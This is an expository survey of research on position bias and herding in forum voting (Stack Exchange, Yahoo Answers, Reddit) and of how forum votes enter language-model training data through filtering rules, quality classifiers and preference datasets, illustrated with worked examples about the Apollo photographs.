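Stack Exchange publishes its records, so researchers can reconstruct what a page looked like just before each vote. In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) did this for 250 of its communities, using about 23 million votes from 2009 to 2014. They recorded each answer's place on the page, score, age, length, readability and links, along with the writer's reputation. They then used logistic regression, a method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several features, to find which of these best predicted which answer would get the next vote.

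The best predictors were an answer's place on the page and its share of all the words in the thread. Once the model included that share, an answer's word count had a slightly negative effect. Voters therefore seem to notice answers that fill more of the screen than the others. Links, readability and the writer's reputation made little difference.

Both place and word share mattered more as the number of answers rose from two to twenty. People may stop comparing answers when there are too many to read, or those who vote late, when threads are long, may be less careful. Either would mean less careful voting on fringe questions if these questions attract long threads on other sites, as they did on Yahoo Answers.

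Acceptance appeared to be a weak measure of an answer's quality. Askers relied on position and word share even more than voters did. Voters were also more likely to choose an answer once the asker had accepted it, although the acceptance mark added no information about the subject. The correlation between an answer's score and its acceptance was only 0.1 to 0.2. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that a high score may be the better sign of quality, partly because voters need some reputation before they can vote.

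Better answers tend to rise, so these data cannot show how much of the top answer's advantage comes from its position. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, dealt with this by shuffling the answers. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to pick the most correct answer to each of ten questions from Stack Exchange's board for people learning English. Each question came with its two or eight oldest answers. One group saw the answers in random order without scores. A second group saw them with invented scores, sorted from highest to lowest, so the order was still random but looked like the result of voting.

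With eight answers, both groups preferred those near the top. With two answers and no scores, workers slightly favored the second, which the researchers could not explain. When the researchers showed scores, the first of two answers got 58 per cent of the choices, and the first four of eight got 68 per cent. Workers also moved their mouse over the lower answers less often when scores were visible. But in a given position, a higher invented score did not make an answer significantly more popular.

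The same researchers also found a natural experiment, a real-world change that works like random assignment. Until August 2009, Stack Exchange listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, and after that in random order. On Stack Overflow, an older answer was up to 30 per cent more likely to get the next vote when it always came first than when the order was random. In threads with about fifteen answers, the older of two tied answers got roughly 45 per cent of the votes under the old rule and 35 per cent under the new one. If 35 per cent is the average of its shares in first and second place, its share in second place would be about 25 per cent.

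### Estimating the effect of early votes

In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) tried to measure social influence and position bias from ordinary records, without a randomized experiment. They used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the outcome only by changing the suspected cause. Economists have used this method to study whether education raises earnings. Able people may both study longer and earn more, so a simple comparison misstates the effect of education. Living near a college makes people more likely to attend one but should not directly raise their pay, so if people who grew up near a college earn more, education is the likely reason.

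In a forum thread, the hidden factor is the quality of the answer, which attracts both early and late votes. Dev and colleagues chose two instruments: how soon after the question an answer arrived, and whether it came first, second or later. An early answer has more time to gather its first votes. They argued that, once those first votes are in, its arrival time should not matter to later voters. The calculation has two steps:

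1. Predict each answer's early votes and early position from its arrival time, its order of arrival and the writer's past scores.
2. Predict its later votes from those predicted values, again allowing for the writer's past scores.

The second step uses only the part of an answer's early success that its timing explains, which should exclude the effect of quality. Dev and colleagues applied the method to Stack Exchange's sites for English, mathematics and general computing (Super User), and compared the results with those of ordinary regression, which does not remove that effect. The figures below are regression coefficients, where a larger number means a stronger effect, and early votes are the first 5 per cent in a thread.

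| Site | Early votes, ordinary regression | Early votes, instrumental variables | Position, ordinary regression | Position, instrumental variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

Ordinary regression made early votes look about twice as influential as they were because it attributed the effect of quality to them. The remaining effect was clear on all three sites. On English and Super User, position mattered more than ordinary regression suggested, and on mathematics it mattered about as much.

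The direction of the position effect is uncertain. In the paper's worked example, position 1 is the top of the page, so a positive coefficient should mean that lower answers gained more votes later. Dev and colleagues interpret it as an advantage for answers near the top, which is correct only if their data used the opposite scale.

The method also depends on assumptions that nobody can test with these data. Arrival time could affect later votes directly, for instance if people who answer late read and correct the earlier answers. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, object that the approach cannot separate social influence from position bias, although Dev and colleagues designed it to do so.

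The instrument for reputation was the popularity of the questions a writer had already answered, since answering popular questions earns more points whatever the writer's ability. Reputation points had only a small effect on votes, which fits what Burghardt and colleagues found in 2016. Gold badges, which are rare, had a much larger effect. It was about twice as strong on the English site as on the mathematics site, perhaps because readers can check a proof more easily than a judgment about usage.

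Liu and colleagues estimate an answer's quality by modeling the circumstances of each vote:

P(upvote) = σ(q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D))

Here q is the answer's quality, R the share of its earlier votes that were positive, L its relative length and D its place on the page, with 1 at the top. The function σ turns the sum into a probability. If two answers have three upvotes each, but one got them all in first place and the other got them all in second, the model gives the one in second place a higher q, because upvotes are harder to get lower on the page.

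The researchers fitted the model to the 120 largest Stack Exchange communities. Voters on the mathematics sites tended to agree with the existing majority but were little influenced by what was currently popular. Voters on the politics and philosophy sites followed the majority less but responded strongly to popular discussions. The new rankings matched quality ratings from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, better than the sites' own rankings did. This is weak evidence about accuracy, since a language model may favor fluent answers just as voters do.

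### Why the results on social influence differ

All the research on Stack Exchange points to an effect of position, but studies disagree on whether people also follow the score itself. Muchnik and colleagues found that they do, at least for upvotes, and so did Dev and colleagues. In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt and colleagues called this bandwagon effect "not very significant" on Stack Exchange, and the later experiment found almost none after allowing for position.

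The distinction between social influence and position bias is partly a matter of definition. On a site that sorts by score, a voter may trust the first answer because it must have the most votes. That is social influence in the everyday sense, but a test that holds position constant will count it as position bias. Burghardt and colleagues raise this possibility and note that their experiment did not fully separate score from position because they always put the highest score first.

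The tasks also differed. Mechanical Turk workers had to choose one answer per question, whereas users of the news site could vote or move on. Muchnik and colleagues attribute part of the effect they found to more people voting, which cannot happen when everyone has to choose. The topics differed too, since a large share of Stack Exchange is about computing, and the news site showed no herding on information technology. The low estimates from Stack Exchange may therefore be right for code but too low for politics or vaccines. None of these researchers tested fringe questions separately.

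### A wrong answer that stays on top

Suppose someone asks why the Apollo photographs show no stars. The first person to reply says NASA took them in a studio, and that answer gets 20 upvotes. Someone else later explains, correctly, that the astronauts set their cameras for bright, sunlit ground, so the exposures were too short to record faint stars. The site sorts answers by score, and another 500 people each upvote one of the two.

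The Mechanical Turk experiment gives a rough idea of how many would simply pick the first. With two answers and visible scores, 58 per cent of choices went to the top answer, although the order was random. That is what would happen if 16 per cent of people always chose the top answer and the rest split evenly (0.16 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.58). Now suppose that the other 84 per cent read both answers, and that 55 per cent of them prefer the right one. While the wrong answer is on top, its share of new votes is:

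0.16 + 0.84 × 0.45 = 0.538

So the wrong answer keeps pulling ahead, even though most people who compare the two prefer the other. The chance that the right answer ever overtakes it is less than 5 per cent. The average final scores depend heavily on what the 500 voters see first:

| Order on the page | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer first | 289 | 231 |
| Random order for each voter | 249 | 271 |
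| Right answer first | 209 | 311 |

The result changes if 70 per cent of careful readers prefer the right answer. The wrong one then gets only 41 per cent of the vote and loses its lead after about 114 new votes. In general, if a share s of voters always picks the top answer, the wrong answer keeps its place only if the share of careful readers who prefer the right one is below 0.5/(1 − s), which is about 60 per cent here. Position bias of this size can protect a mistake where readers are almost evenly divided, as they might be in a community with many believers, but it only delays the correction where a larger majority recognizes the mistake.

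### Are the chosen answers true?

Researchers know less about whether winning answers are accurate. *Vaccine information seeking on social Q&A services*, a study of Yahoo Answers, comes closest to a fringe subject. Pro-vaccine and anti-vaccine answers appeared among the best answers in proportion to their numbers, so choosing a best answer neither removed anti-vaccine advice nor gave it an advantage. If 30 per cent of all answers had discouraged vaccination, for example, about 30 per cent of the best answers would have too.

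Askers and voters were twice as likely to choose an answer if a health professional had written it, whether it encouraged or discouraged vaccination. Following a nurse's advice is usually sensible for someone who cannot judge the evidence, but it also makes people more likely to choose answers from nurses who are wrong or from people who only claim to be nurses.

According to Technion, the 694 Americans who rated Yahoo answers in the accompanying online experiment did generally put more trust in writers who encouraged vaccination, although this was less true of those who were hesitant about vaccines. The participants also trusted health professionals more than parents, and parents more than people who gave no background. The people who chose best answers on the site had often asked the question themselves, and may have had stronger feelings about it than paid or volunteer raters.

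On other sites, the effect of credentials varies. Lee (2020), in *Examining social media communication about childhood vaccination*, found that answers to a question on Quora generally got more upvotes when they were by health professionals, as did those with factual arguments. *Factors Influencing the Popularity of a Health-Related Answer* found that answers about the HPV vaccine on Zhihu attracted more votes and comments when the writer had many followers and no professional identity. Long, vivid accounts of getting the vaccine also did better there than answers about its benefits and risks.

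Ben-Sasson, Pelleg and Yom-Tov (2016), in *The Quality of Online Answers to Parents*, compared the answers parents chose as best with those clinicians chose. They took 50 Yahoo Answers questions from parents who suspected their child had autism, with a total of 371 answers. Two experts on autism coded the answers and picked the best one for each question without knowing which the site's users had chosen. Parents had picked a best answer for 29 questions, and the experts agreed with 31 per cent of those choices.

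Agreement with the experts was low, but better than chance. With about seven answers per question, picking at random would match the experts roughly 14 per cent of the time. The researchers report a kappa of 0.19, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chu and colleagues found a closer match of 60 per cent for health answers in general.

Parents and clinicians both favored answers that described signs of autism or gave evidence. The parents also liked personal accounts, which made up 59 per cent of the answers they chose as best and 21 per cent of the others. The clinicians preferred answers that told the parent to see a professional, which made up 74 per cent of their choices and 44 per cent of the rest. When a parent and the clinicians chose different answers, the parent's was not necessarily false, since several answers to one question can be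 sound. The two clinicians often disagreed about which answer was best and had to settle on a joint choice.

Personal stories also did well on Medical Sciences Stack Exchange, whose users generally discourage them. Fu examined 875 answers to 511 vaccine questions. Askers had accepted 323 of the answers, or 37 per cent. For each feature of an answer, Fu reports an odds ratio, the factor by which the feature multiplies the odds of acceptance (the chance that an answer is accepted divided by the chance that it is not).

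| Feature of the answer | Odds ratio for acceptance | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Includes personal experience | 1.48 | Yes |
| Acknowledges the asker's concern | 1.33 | Yes |
| Each data source cited | 1.31 | Yes |
| Recommends an action | 1.26 | Yes |
| Writer says they are a health professional | 1.20 | Yes |
| Each research paper cited | 1.20 | Yes |
| Each mention of a health authority | 1.17 | No |
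| Each hedging term | 0.93 | No |

Fu describes such answers as 47.8 per cent more likely to be accepted, but that figure is the increase in the odds. An answer with a 37 per cent chance of acceptance has odds of 0.37/0.63, or 0.59. Multiplying those odds by 1.48 gives 0.87, a chance of about 46 per cent, so the chance rises by about a quarter.

Askers rewarded evidence here, which is encouraging, but they also rewarded anecdotes, and an anecdote about a vaccine injury can be moving without showing what caused the injury. Hedging made no clear difference, so these data show little sign that askers punished writers for sounding unsure. Fu did not check whether the accepted answers were correct. Questions also averaged fewer than two answers, so askers often had little to choose from.

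### Where votes track expertise

Votes carry some information about quality. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, Burghardt and colleagues averaged each answer's popularity over all the positions where it appeared. The same answers then tended to be popular in both groups of workers, with correlations of 0.67 for two answers and 0.80 for eight. People seem to agree fairly well on which answers they like once the effect of position is removed.

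Adamic and colleagues took 100 Yahoo Answers questions each from programming, cancer and celebrities, and judged by hand how well the replies answered them. The answers that users had chosen as best were mostly the ones the researchers would have picked, and many of the rest were good second or third choices. A good answer can therefore lose because another good answer won, so labeling every unchosen answer as bad would mislabel some good ones.

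They also tested whether specialists did better, by measuring how widely 41,266 users with at least forty answers each had spread those answers over the site's categories. Across the whole site, a wider spread had almost no correlation with the share of best answers (−0.02). Within Computers & Internet, the correlation was −0.22, so people who kept to fewer subjects did somewhat better. Among narrower categories, the link between focus and success was clearest in physics, chemistry, mathematics and biology, and less clear in programming, gardening and dogs.

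Answering many questions about one subject does not prove that someone understands it, and −0.22 is a modest correlation. Length was also a strong predictor. Using it alone, Adamic and colleagues correctly guessed whether an answer was the best one about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. They also cite earlier research on the comments askers left when choosing a best answer, which found that only 17 per cent concerned the content, such as its accuracy or detail, while 33 per cent concerned agreement, feelings or emotional support.

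Someone who asks whether a planet is hiding behind the Sun can't check the answer as easily as a programmer who can run the code or a student who can look in the textbook. In alternative medicine and in religion and spirituality, Adamic and colleagues found no relationship between how much a person specialized in the category and how often their answers won.

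## Corpus audits: how answers and votes enter training data

Votes can affect both where an answer appears on the page and whether it becomes training text. The evidence comes from corpus audits, in which researchers examine a training set's contents and filtering rules. An audit can show what text a developer used to train a model and in what proportions, but not what the model learned from it.

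OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the training mixes of their leading models. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney et al., 2024) noted that the makers of closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their data, not even its size. Companies that let anyone download their models, such as the makers of Llama and Mistral, give at most a coarse description of their data, according to *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024). Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from a few open projects, especially the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that releases its training data.

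### Stack Exchange answers in OLMo 2

The pretraining mix for OLMo 2 has 3.9 trillion tokens and no separate forum section. Web pages make up 95 per cent of it, and the rest is code, academic papers, mathematics and Wikipedia. The developers added forum answers deliberately only in midtraining. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, took a public copy of all 186 Stack Exchange forums from September 2024 and applied three rules:

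1. The question must have an accepted answer.
2. The question must have at least 3 votes.
3. The answer must have at least 5 votes.

They then joined each question and answer into one document. This left 2.48 million documents totaling 1.26 billion tokens, or about 500 tokens each. The first rule applies to the question, so the dataset could apparently include a competing answer with five votes as well as the accepted one.

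Using the same thresholds for every site favors busy ones. Five votes are easy to get on Stack Overflow but much harder on a small site such as Medical Sciences. Early answers also have an advantage. Skeptics Stack Exchange belongs to the network, so its referenced answers about Moon hoaxes and miracle cures can pass the filter. The rules select these answers for popularity, but they may be some of the most careful answers to fringe questions in the mix.

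The developers repeated the Stack Exchange documents in the larger midtraining mixes:

| Size of midtraining mix | Copies of each document | Stack Exchange share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 billion tokens | 1 | 2.45% |
| 100 billion tokens | 2 | 2.47% |
| 300 billion tokens | 4 | 1.68% |

The same 1.26 billion tokens would have made up 0.03 per cent of the pretraining mix. Saving them for midtraining made their share about 75 times as large in the smallest midtraining mix.

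It is hard to tell how much the filtered answers helped. Walsh and colleagues tested a mix that included them and a much larger set of worked instructions called FLAN. The model scored 46 per cent on 200 school mathematics problems, compared with 28.5 per cent for a similar mix without either, but its average on a group of multiple-choice tests was one point lower. The comparison mix already contained an older copy of Stack Exchange, and the two mixes also differed in other ways. None of these tests was designed to measure answers to fringe questions.

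### Reddit comments in Dolma

Dolma is a corpus of three trillion tokens that the same institute built for its first OLMo models. About 3 per cent of it comes from Reddit posts written between December 2005 and March 2023. Soldaini and colleagues kept a comment only if it had a vote score of at least 3 and was at least 500 characters long. Posts that opened a thread had to be at least 400 characters long, and they describe no minimum score for these.

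They set the vote threshold because, they wrote, low-scoring comments are more likely to be buried deep in a thread or to provoke emotional arguments. That reason has little to do with accuracy. The length rule may matter more for fringe questions. It requires 500 characters, or roughly 85 words, so it excludes "No, astronomers would have seen it by now" even if that answer has a thousand votes, but allows a long description of Nibiru's orbit that has only three.

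The team also dropped posts that moderators had removed, so strict moderation, such as that on r/AskHistorians, affects what the corpus contains. If moderators deleted a speculative answer before the archive was made, or the archive recorded the deletion, the model did not train on that answer.

A blocklist excluded another 26,123 Reddit communities. Soldaini and colleagues made it by merging several lists of banned communities and adding any community where more than 10 per cent of posts were tagged as adult. They did not select communities for spreading conspiracy theories, but the list probably includes some conspiracy boards that Reddit had banned, such as r/pizzagate (banned in 2016) and r/greatawakening, a board for followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory (banned in 2018). Reddit has not banned r/conspiracy, its best-known conspiracy board, so neither criterion gives a reason to expect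 it on the list.

To decide how to format the threads, Soldaini and colleagues also trained small models on three versions of the data: one with whole threads, one with each thread's comments joined into a dialogue, and one with every post and comment as a separate document. They used the last version for the corpus because it gave the best test results. The formatting that held threads together in the other versions may have interfered with training.

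Storing each post as a separate document separates questions from their corrections. A long, worried post asking when Nibiru will arrive becomes one document, and the reply explaining that the planet doesn't exist becomes another. The model can still learn from both, but without the link showing that the second answers the first. That link is the most useful part of the exchange when a question assumes something false.

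Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could inspect all of a corpus this large. The institute's later models use less of it. OLMo 2's pretraining mix includes academic papers and Wikipedia from a newer version of Dolma, but not the Reddit collection.

### Reddit rewritten as flashcards

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the next generation, which uses Reddit material again, this time as synthetic question-and-answer text. This set, Reddit To Flashcards, makes up about 5.9 per cent of the 100-billion-token midtraining mix and contains nearly five times as much text as the filtered Stack Exchange answers in OLMo 2.

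Rewriting a text can change how confident it sounds. Suppose a Reddit user writes, "I think the stars don't show up because the cameras were set for bright light, but I'm no photographer." A flashcard based on this comment might pair the question "Why do the Apollo photographs show no stars?" with the answer "The exposures were too short." The answer is correct, but it leaves out the user's hedges and any replies that disagreed. If the user had guessed wrong, the rewrite could make the mistake sound just as certain.

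The developers judged their midtraining data mainly by its results. They tested individual sources in small training runs, then tested whole mixes for how good the resulting model was and how well it responded to post-training. If flashcards improve a model's scores on knowledge tests, the cards are probably right about much of what those tests cover. But a few thousand false cards about vaccines might not noticeably change an average score. The institute has released the data, so outsiders could grade a sample of the cards, much as Shachaf graded answers from Yahoo.

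### A quality filter that learned from Reddit

Forum votes have a less visible influence on the choice of ordinary web pages. DataComp-LM is a project for comparing ways of building training sets, and its own set supplied the web pages for OLMo 2. Li and colleagues made it as follows:

1. They took 200 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.
2. They extracted the text, removed spam and other junk with simple rules, and deleted duplicates.
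3. They collected roughly 200,000 examples of good text. Some came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers, and the others were high-scoring posts from r/explainlikeimfive.
4. They took a similar number of random web pages for contrast.
5. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell the two groups apart.
6. They scored the remaining web pages with this classifier and kept the top 10 per cent, which came to 3.8 trillion tokens.

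The classifier, called fastText, is very simple. It learns a weight for each word and each pair of neighboring words, and averages the weights over the page:

P(good) = σ(b + (1/n) Σ w)

Here w is the weight of a word or pair, n is how many there are, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. Phrases that are common in patient explanations should raise the score, and those such as "add to cart" should lower it. The formula has no term for truth. A clear essay claiming that NASA faked the Moon landings shares much of its vocabulary with a clear essay rebutting that claim, so the two would probably get similar scores.

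Li and colleagues chose these examples of good text because they led to higher test scores. A model trained on the pages selected with them scored 41.0 on a combined measure of 22 tests, compared with 35.7 when the examples came from Wikipedia and 37.5 when they came from a mixture like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3. The researchers also found that people's judgments of quality were of limited use for choosing training pages.

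In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues replaced a third of the training text with curated text from Stack Exchange, Wikipedia, books, papers and code. This improved the results for three less carefully filtered collections of web pages but lowered the score for the collection made with this filter from 31.1 to 29.9. Forum answers were therefore more useful to them as examples for the filter than as part of the added training text.

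This route affects far more text than the others. Votes on one Reddit board helped the filter select pages about gardening, religion and medicine that nobody on Reddit had voted on. Yu and colleagues found false presuppositions in a quarter of questions on the same board. Many of its top replies begin by correcting the asker, so the filter's classifier may have learned to favor words such as "actually". If so, it would favor pages that claim to correct the official account of the Moon landings as well as pages that correct myths.

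*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes the filter's examples of good text as mostly conversations with GPT-4, so the filter may reflect chatbots' style more than Reddit's.

### How filters change the share of forum pages

Wettig and colleagues measured what such filters keep. They used a large language model to sort web pages into 24 formats and 24 topics, trained a smaller model on those labels, and used it to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens. They then compared the results of applying two filters: the DataComp-LM classifier and FineWeb-Edu, which rates pages for educational value and was trained on a language model's ratings.

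| Format | Before filtering | After DataComp-LM filter | After FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 12.4% | 4.4% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 6.9% | 15.2% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 4.9% | 9.7% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 2.8% | 4.1% |

The DataComp-LM filter more than tripled the share of question-and-answer forums, such as Quora and Stack Exchange. It also increased the share of comment sections, a category that includes other discussion boards because the language model could not reliably tell them apart. Before filtering, the two categories together held about as much text as news articles. Afterwards they held nearly four times as much. FineWeb-Edu also raised the share of question-and-answer forums, but it cut comment sections by almost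 half and greatly favored encyclopedic and academic pages.

The choice of filter therefore affects which kinds of writing about vaccines or the Moon landings end up in a model's training data. It also affects the share of text on broad topics. Health rose from 6.5 per cent of the text to 7.6 per cent with the DataComp-LM filter and 14.3 per cent with FineWeb-Edu. Politics rose from 7.9 per cent to 12.4 per cent with DataComp-LM and 8.5 per cent with FineWeb-Edu.

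If question-and-answer forums make up 2.6 per cent of OLMo 2's 3.71 trillion tokens of web pages, they supply roughly 96 billion tokens, over 75 times as many as in the Stack Exchange set that Walsh and colleagues filtered by votes. The forum pages had no vote threshold, so an answer that two people had voted down could enter the training data along with the accepted one.

The estimate could be well off. Wettig and colleagues applied the filter to a different sample and kept a larger share, about 15 per cent. Their small labeling model agreed with the large one on about 92 per cent of the formats that the large one labeled with fairly high confidence, and a few errors can noticeably change a category that starts at 0.8 per cent. But the true figure would have to be far lower for the hand-picked answers to outnumber the rest.

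The forum pages that pass the filter are also unlikely to be typical. Wettig and colleagues trained models on randomly chosen pages, matching each filter's mix of topics and formats. These models achieved 84 per cent of the average improvement from FineWeb-Edu but only 35 per cent of that from the DataComp-LM filter, which seems to depend more on picking particular pages within each category. It is unknown whether those pages are more accurate, since the labels describe topic and format, and Wettig and colleagues list factual errors among the things their categories miss.

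### Turning votes into labels

Developers can also use votes to teach a preference model which of two answers is better. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a method for this in 2021. They gave each Stack Exchange answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

An answer with a negative vote total received a score of −1. Each question contributed one pair of answers with different scores, and the higher-scoring answer was labeled as better. Questions whose answers all had the same score were skipped.

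Suppose that someone has asked why the Apollo photographs show no stars, and that the question has five answers (the votes are invented):

| Answer | Upvotes | log₂(1 + upvotes) | Accepted? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exposures were too short to record stars | 12 | 3.70 | Yes | 5 |
| NASA took the photographs in a studio | 20 | 4.39 | No | 4 |
| The sunlit ground was too bright | 15 | 4.00 | No | 4 |
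| "Good question, I've wondered too" | 0 | 0.00 | No | 0 |
| An insult | −2 | – | No | −1 |

The correct answer about exposures has fewer votes than the studio answer but scores higher because the asker accepted it. Acceptance adds as much to the score as doubling the number of upvotes (strictly, upvotes plus one). An asker who believed in the hoax might have accepted the studio answer instead. That answer would then score 5 and the one about exposures 4, which would reverse the label.

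The logarithm and the rounding reduce the effect of small leads. In the earlier example, the wrong answer that stayed on top finished with 289 votes and the right one with 231. Both score 8, so the pair would produce no label if the asker had accepted neither. But rounding also creates arbitrary boundaries. An answer with 22 upvotes scores 5 and one with 21 scores 4, so a single vote can determine whether a pair of answers produces a label.

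The training procedure then adjusts the preference model to give the better answer a higher score, r, using this penalty for each pair:

penalty = ln(1 + e^(r(worse) − r(better)))

The penalty is 0.69 if the model gives both answers the same score. It falls to 0.13 if the model scores the "better" answer 2 points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores that answer 2 points lower. The number of votes doesn't appear in this formula, so a pair of answers with vote scores of 5 and 4 counts as much as a pair with 9 and 0.

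The team made 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange and 1.1 million from Reddit. For Reddit, they used about fifty boards they considered the best, including r/AskHistorians, r/askscience and r/explainlikeimfive, and no conspiracy boards. Another 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia pages before and after an editor undid suspected vandalism. Those pairs are probably a better guide to truth than the forum pairs, because vandalism is often deliberately false.

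In the version that worked best, the researchers split up each pair of answers and trained the model to label the winner "good" and the loser "bad" separately. They thought this worked better because a model that had learned a detailed ranking from one source had to unlearn it for the next. But this method treats a sound second-best answer as bad.

The preference models trained on votes only in the first stage, then on smaller sets of examples for particular tasks, such as judging summaries or moral choices. Starting with votes helped the larger models most when they had only a few hundred or a few thousand of these examples. The experiments are evidence that forum votes can be useful to a developer, but not that Anthropic uses them to train its current models.

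The same project also used Stack Exchange to train models to behave like a helpful assistant without needing a long set of instructions each time. The team ran their largest model with the instructions and trained models to match its predictions without them. Half of the text for this training came from Stack Exchange, with a label presenting the forum's answers as the assistant's own words.

### Correcting for early posting

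The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, released in 2022, contains 385,000 comparisons of comments from 18 Reddit boards, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. As *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains, one comment counts as preferred to another only if it was written later and still got a higher score. According to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), this rule avoids a bias in favor of older posts that an earlier dataset based on r/explainlikeimfive did not correct.

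Suppose that someone posts the studio explanation of the Apollo photographs at ten o'clock and someone else explains the camera settings at noon. The outcome depends on the final scores:

| Studio answer (10:00) | Camera answer (12:00) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | None, because the older comment may have won through its head start |
| 60 | 80 | The camera answer is better |

In the first case, the rule helps by not treating a false answer as an example of a good one when it leads only because it came first. But the rule works the same way for true answers. If the true camera answer had come first and the false studio answer had overtaken it, the dataset would label the studio answer as better.

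Under this rule, the preferred comment in each pair is always the newer one, so the first comment in a thread can never be preferred, even if it is an expert's correct answer. The rule corrects only for timing, so a later comment can still be preferred for telling a community of believers what they want to hear.

A label also doesn't show how close the vote was. *VPO* (2024) uses both comments' vote scores to calculate how likely people are to prefer one over the other, so a narrow win can count for less than a landslide. This makes better use of the votes, but if a community strongly favors a false answer, the model would also learn that preference more firmly.

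Researchers still use the dataset. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* takes training examples from it and measures the results with SteamSHP, a preference model trained partly on these Reddit comparisons. A model can score well on such a test by writing what Reddit voters tend to like, whether or not it is accurate.

### How well upvotes predict what people prefer

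In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested how well a preference model performs when trained only on upvotes. They used 905,000 Stack Exchange questions, each with at least one pair of answers in which the more popular had 30 per cent more upvotes. They expected the votes to be noisy, partly because of position bias and herding.

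Unlike the Anthropic team, they made the size of the lead count. The model had to score the better answer higher by at least a margin:

margin = log₁₀(upvotes of better answer / upvotes of worse answer)

With 100 upvotes against 10, the scores had to be 1 point apart. With 13 against 10, a gap of 0.11 was enough.

They then added other kinds of training pairs, each meant to teach a principle. To teach relevance, they paired an answer to the question with one taken from a related question. Other pairs contrasted ChatGPT's answers with and without good sources. To teach truthfulness, they had a language model break a sourced answer into claims, change them into believable falsehoods, and recombine them into fluent text. Finally, to teach thoroughness, they made pairs by combining the two most popular answers into one.

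The main test used 500 difficult research questions. At least three people compared pairs of answers written by language models, and the researchers checked how often each preference model agreed with the majority.

| What the preference model learned from | Agreement with human judges |
|---|---|
| Upvotes alone | 38.3% |
| Upvotes and relevance | 34.2% |
| The above, plus use of sources | 56.5% |
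| The above, plus truthfulness and relevance of sources | 65.9% |
| The above, plus thoroughness | 66.8% |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 65.4% |

The model trained only on upvotes did worse than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. It did especially badly when comparing GPT-4 with the older ChatGPT. The judges preferred GPT-4's answer in 94 per cent of cases, but the model's choice matched theirs only 28 per cent of the time.

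The model was trained on text written by people and then had to judge text written by machines, which has a different style. Rosset and colleagues suggest that this difference in style, noise in the votes, and a lack of truly irrelevant answers on Stack Exchange caused its errors. The result therefore doesn't show that voters usually choose the worse answer. It is a reason for caution about training a chatbot on forum votes alone, because a chatbot's answers are the kind of text that the model misjudged.

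People's preferences are not a test of truth either. In another comparison, people preferred ChatGPT's answer to the most upvoted human one by 57 to 43 per cent, but that could reflect clearer writing as much as better facts. The researchers also tested their models on held-out pairs for use of sources, relevance of sources and thoroughness, but not for truthfulness, so it is unclear how well the finished model could spot a fluent, believable falsehood. A good answer to a fringe question has to avoid such falsehoods.

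### Licences for forum data

Much of this data was free. Stack Exchange posts carry Creative Commons licences that allow commercial use, and Dolma's Reddit posts came from Pushshift, a research archive. Forums have since begun to sell access. Before its stock-market listing in 2024, Reddit told investors that it had signed data licences worth $203 million in total, for terms of two to three years. Google announced an agreement with Reddit in February 2024, and OpenAI announced one that May. Stack Overflow made agreements with both companies in the same months, and some of its users tried to delete or deface their answers in protest.

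The licences give companies a steady supply of new posts, but the announcements did not give the share of any model's training data that the posts would make up. Companies may also use the posts outside training, such as by looking up a recent thread while answering a question. The terms Reddit gave investors suggest that its first agreements were due to expire from January 2026.

The absence of a licence does not prove that a model was trained without a forum's posts. In June 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic, which had no agreement with it, and accused the company of training Claude on its users' posts without permission. Anthropic disputed the claims.

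## Theory and training experiments: learning from contradictory answers

Filters and votes remove some contradictory answers from a training set, but many remain. What a model learns from them depends first on the training objective.

### Why a model matches frequencies

Researchers call the average pretraining penalty, −ln p per token, the cross-entropy loss. Suppose that the training text contains ten answers to "Did NASA fake the Moon landings?", of which six debunk the claim and four endorse it. Suppose also that nothing in the surrounding text hints at which kind comes next. If the model gives a debunking answer the probability q, its average penalty is:

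L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest where the slope of this curve is zero:

−0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q) = 0, so q = 0.6

The best prediction is therefore 0.6 for debunking and 0.4 for endorsing, the same as the shares in the text. Any other prediction costs more:

| Probability given to debunking | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 |

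A model that gave the true answer a probability of 99 per cent would have nearly three times the lowest possible loss, because it would assign very low probability to four of the ten answers. For any number of competing answers, the loss is lowest when each answer's probability equals its share of the text.

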